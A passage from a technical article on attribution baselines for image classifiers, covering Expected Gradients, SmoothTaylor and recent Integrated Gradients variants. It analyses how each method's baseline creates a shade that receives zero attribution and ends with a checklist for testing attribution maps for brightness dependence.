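Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training images themselves as baselines. Their method, Expected Gradients, repeatedly draws a training image $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the path from that image to the picture, and averages the results:

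$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

For the linear network, the attribution is $w(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average value of that pixel over the training images. The pixels of a black beetle can then receive nonzero attribution, but a pixel equal to its average can't. Great grey owls could therefore be neglected, as with centred pixel values. The shade that receives zero attribution may also vary across the image. If many training photographs have sky at the top, for example, it will be lighter there than at the bottom.

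Expected Gradients removes the dependence on the colour encoding, because any change of scale applies to the training images as well as to the image being explained.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG, the plain gradient and random scores on 18 measures. Expected Gradients came first on 17, usually by a small margin. On one measure, for example, it scored 3.731 and IG scored 3.667. The tests used synthetic data with correlated features and no images, so they provide little evidence about dark pixels. The reported p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ was also calculated as if the 18 measures were independent trials, although they are closely related.

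Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than IG before its scores sum to the correct total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) makes the more serious criticism that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This may happen because every path starts from a photograph with its own objects and scenery, and the gradients along the path partly reflect how the network responds to them.

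### SmoothTaylor

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, do without a fixed baseline. They observe that maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects, and that a black image is an outlier for most trained networks anyway. SmoothTaylor takes $R$ noisy copies $z^{(r)}$ of the picture and averages

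$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

The difference in brackets is the added noise with its sign reversed, so the multiplication no longer includes the pixel's brightness. This appears to remove the attribution's dependence on brightness.

But in the linear check, the score approaches zero at every brightness as the number of copies grows, no matter how large $w$ is, because the gradient is $w$ in every copy and the noise averages to zero. In general, for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score approaches $-\sigma^2$ times the average second derivative of the output with respect to the pixel. SmoothTaylor therefore responds to how the gradient changes near the original picture. It can give a positive score to a pixel at a smooth peak, where the plain gradient is zero, but a score near zero to a pixel with a strong,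 steady effect.

Goh and colleagues tested two networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the highest-ranked patches with random noise. They measured the area under the curve of the remaining output, where a lower value is better.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| IG, average over 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 21.02 |
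| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.5$, 200 copies | 21.13 | 20.86 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing zeros with noise, and SmoothTaylor added little. Since the researchers also used noise to cover the patches, the test may favour noise baselines. A version that searched for the best noise level for each picture reached 19.55 and 19.30, but it used the test measure itself to choose the level. None of these figures separates dark from bright pixels.

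### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly refines the choice of baseline or path. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives better baselines more weight instead of weighting them all equally. In the linear check, this moves the blind shade to the weighted average of the baselines. If the weights vary between pictures, the blind shade does too, which makes it harder to detect.

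*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on microscope slides, argues that using a dataset average as the baseline tends to favour the dominant class. To explain why a slide is classified as tumour, its method uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline. The method works on numerical summaries of the patches, so it doesn't correct for pixel brightness. If the same idea were applied to pixels, it would give no attribution to any shade that matched the average of the opposite class.

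Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, change the path but keep the baseline, which is typically black. Their path adds coarse structure first and fine detail later. With a black baseline, a black pixel still gets a score of zero in a linear network, because the path doesn't affect the result. In a deep network it could get a nonzero score, because the coarse versions of the picture may temporarily give that pixel another shade. The maps are less noisy than those of standard IG, but noise is a separate problem from the dependence on brightness.

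*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) still favours a black baseline. It argues that users may choose any image that suits their purpose, but that an all-zero image is closest to how people and models perceive pictures. It also rejects Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, because this makes little sense for networks that output the coordinates of a box around an object.

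Nobody seems to have tested these redesigned methods by inserting the same object in several shades and comparing the scores.

### Where the blind spots move

The table collects the results for the linear network. The signs matter in every row except the one with absolute values.

| Method | Score of the pixel | Shade that scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $w$ | None |
| IG, black baseline | $wx$ | Black |
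| IG, average over black and white | $w(x - 0.5)$ | Mid-grey |
| IG, absolute values added over black and white | $\lvert w\rvert$ | None |
| IG, most distant baseline | $w(x-1)$ if dark, $wx$ if bright | None |
| IG, blurred baseline | $w(x - \text{local average})$ | The shade of the surroundings |
| IG, average over uniform noise | $w(x - 0.5)$ | Mid-grey |
| Expected Gradients | $w(x - \mu)$ | The training average at that position |
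| SmoothTaylor, Gaussian noise | Approaches 0 | Every shade |

Deep networks can behave differently, because the gradient changes along the path. Take a network with a single pixel that detects mid-grey:

$$f = 1 - |2x - 1|$$

One example is a model that takes a one-pixel picture and outputs 1 for mid-grey and 0 for both black and white. With only one pixel, completeness makes the IG score equal to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline. A mid-grey pixel scores 1 with either a black or a white baseline, so the blind spot at mid-grey disappears. A black pixel scores 0 with both baselines, even when we add absolute values, although painting it mid-grey would raise the output from 0 to 1. Expected Gradients does better. If the training images contain all shades equally often, it gives −0.5 to the black pixel and 0.5 to the mid-grey one.

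Sturmfels and colleagues describe a trained network that probably works in a similar way. They altered MNIST so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. IG with a black baseline always gives the patch zero attribution when the digit is 0. The patches for 4 and 5 are close to the average shade, where Expected Gradients would give almost no attribution in a linear network. But to recognise a 4 from the patch, the network has to respond more strongly to one grey than to lighter or darker shades, as the mid-grey detector does, so Expected Gradients can still give the patch some attribution.

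Averaging over baselines also makes it less clear what a map explains. Expected Gradients scores explain why the output differs from the average output for training images. Averaging over black and white baselines compares the output with the average of two outputs, which may not be the output for any single image. Adding absolute values removes the blind spot in the linear case, but the total no longer matches any difference in output, and the map no longer shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. For someone who wants to know why a lesion looks malignant rather than benign, a benign lesion may be a better baseline than any of these, though it has its own blind spot.

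### Checking a map for brightness dependence

Someone reading an attribution map can learn a good deal without a new method if they have access to the network.

1. Write down the colour encoding and the baseline, including which shade the value 0 stands for. "Zero baseline" is not enough, because after normalisation zero may be a mid-tone. Note also how the software handles signs. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, for example, offers one display that adds absolute values over the colour channels and another that keeps the signs. Taking absolute values at the display stage doesn't repair an averaged map, since $|w(x-0.5)|$ is still zero at mid-grey.

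2. Plot each pixel's score against its value, one colour channel at a time, over many pictures. If the scores narrow to zero around one shade, that shade is probably a blind spot. For IG, make the same plot for the accumulated gradients without the distance factor. If these don't narrow at that shade, the multiplication is responsible. If they do, the network may really be less sensitive there. For Expected Gradients, plot the scores against the pixel's distance from the training average at its position, because the blind shade varies across the picture.

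3. Repeat the map with a second baseline that is far from the first, such as white after black. Check each time that the scores add up to the difference in output, and use more steps if they don't. (Sturmfels and colleagues used 500.) A dark region that appears only with the white baseline shouldn't count as unimportant on the first map. It needs a direct test, such as changing the region and recording the output.

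4. Reverse the encoding and adjust the first layer so that the network's function stays the same. With $u = 1 - x$, a first-layer unit that computed $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ needs the weights $-w_i$ and the bias $b + \sum_i w_i$. Any padding with zeros becomes padding with ones. Confirm that the outputs match before comparing the maps, and ignore the sign for the plain gradient, which flips. If an IG map changes, the software has probably kept its baseline of zeros. If it doesn't change, the encoding is not the problem, but the baseline still may be.
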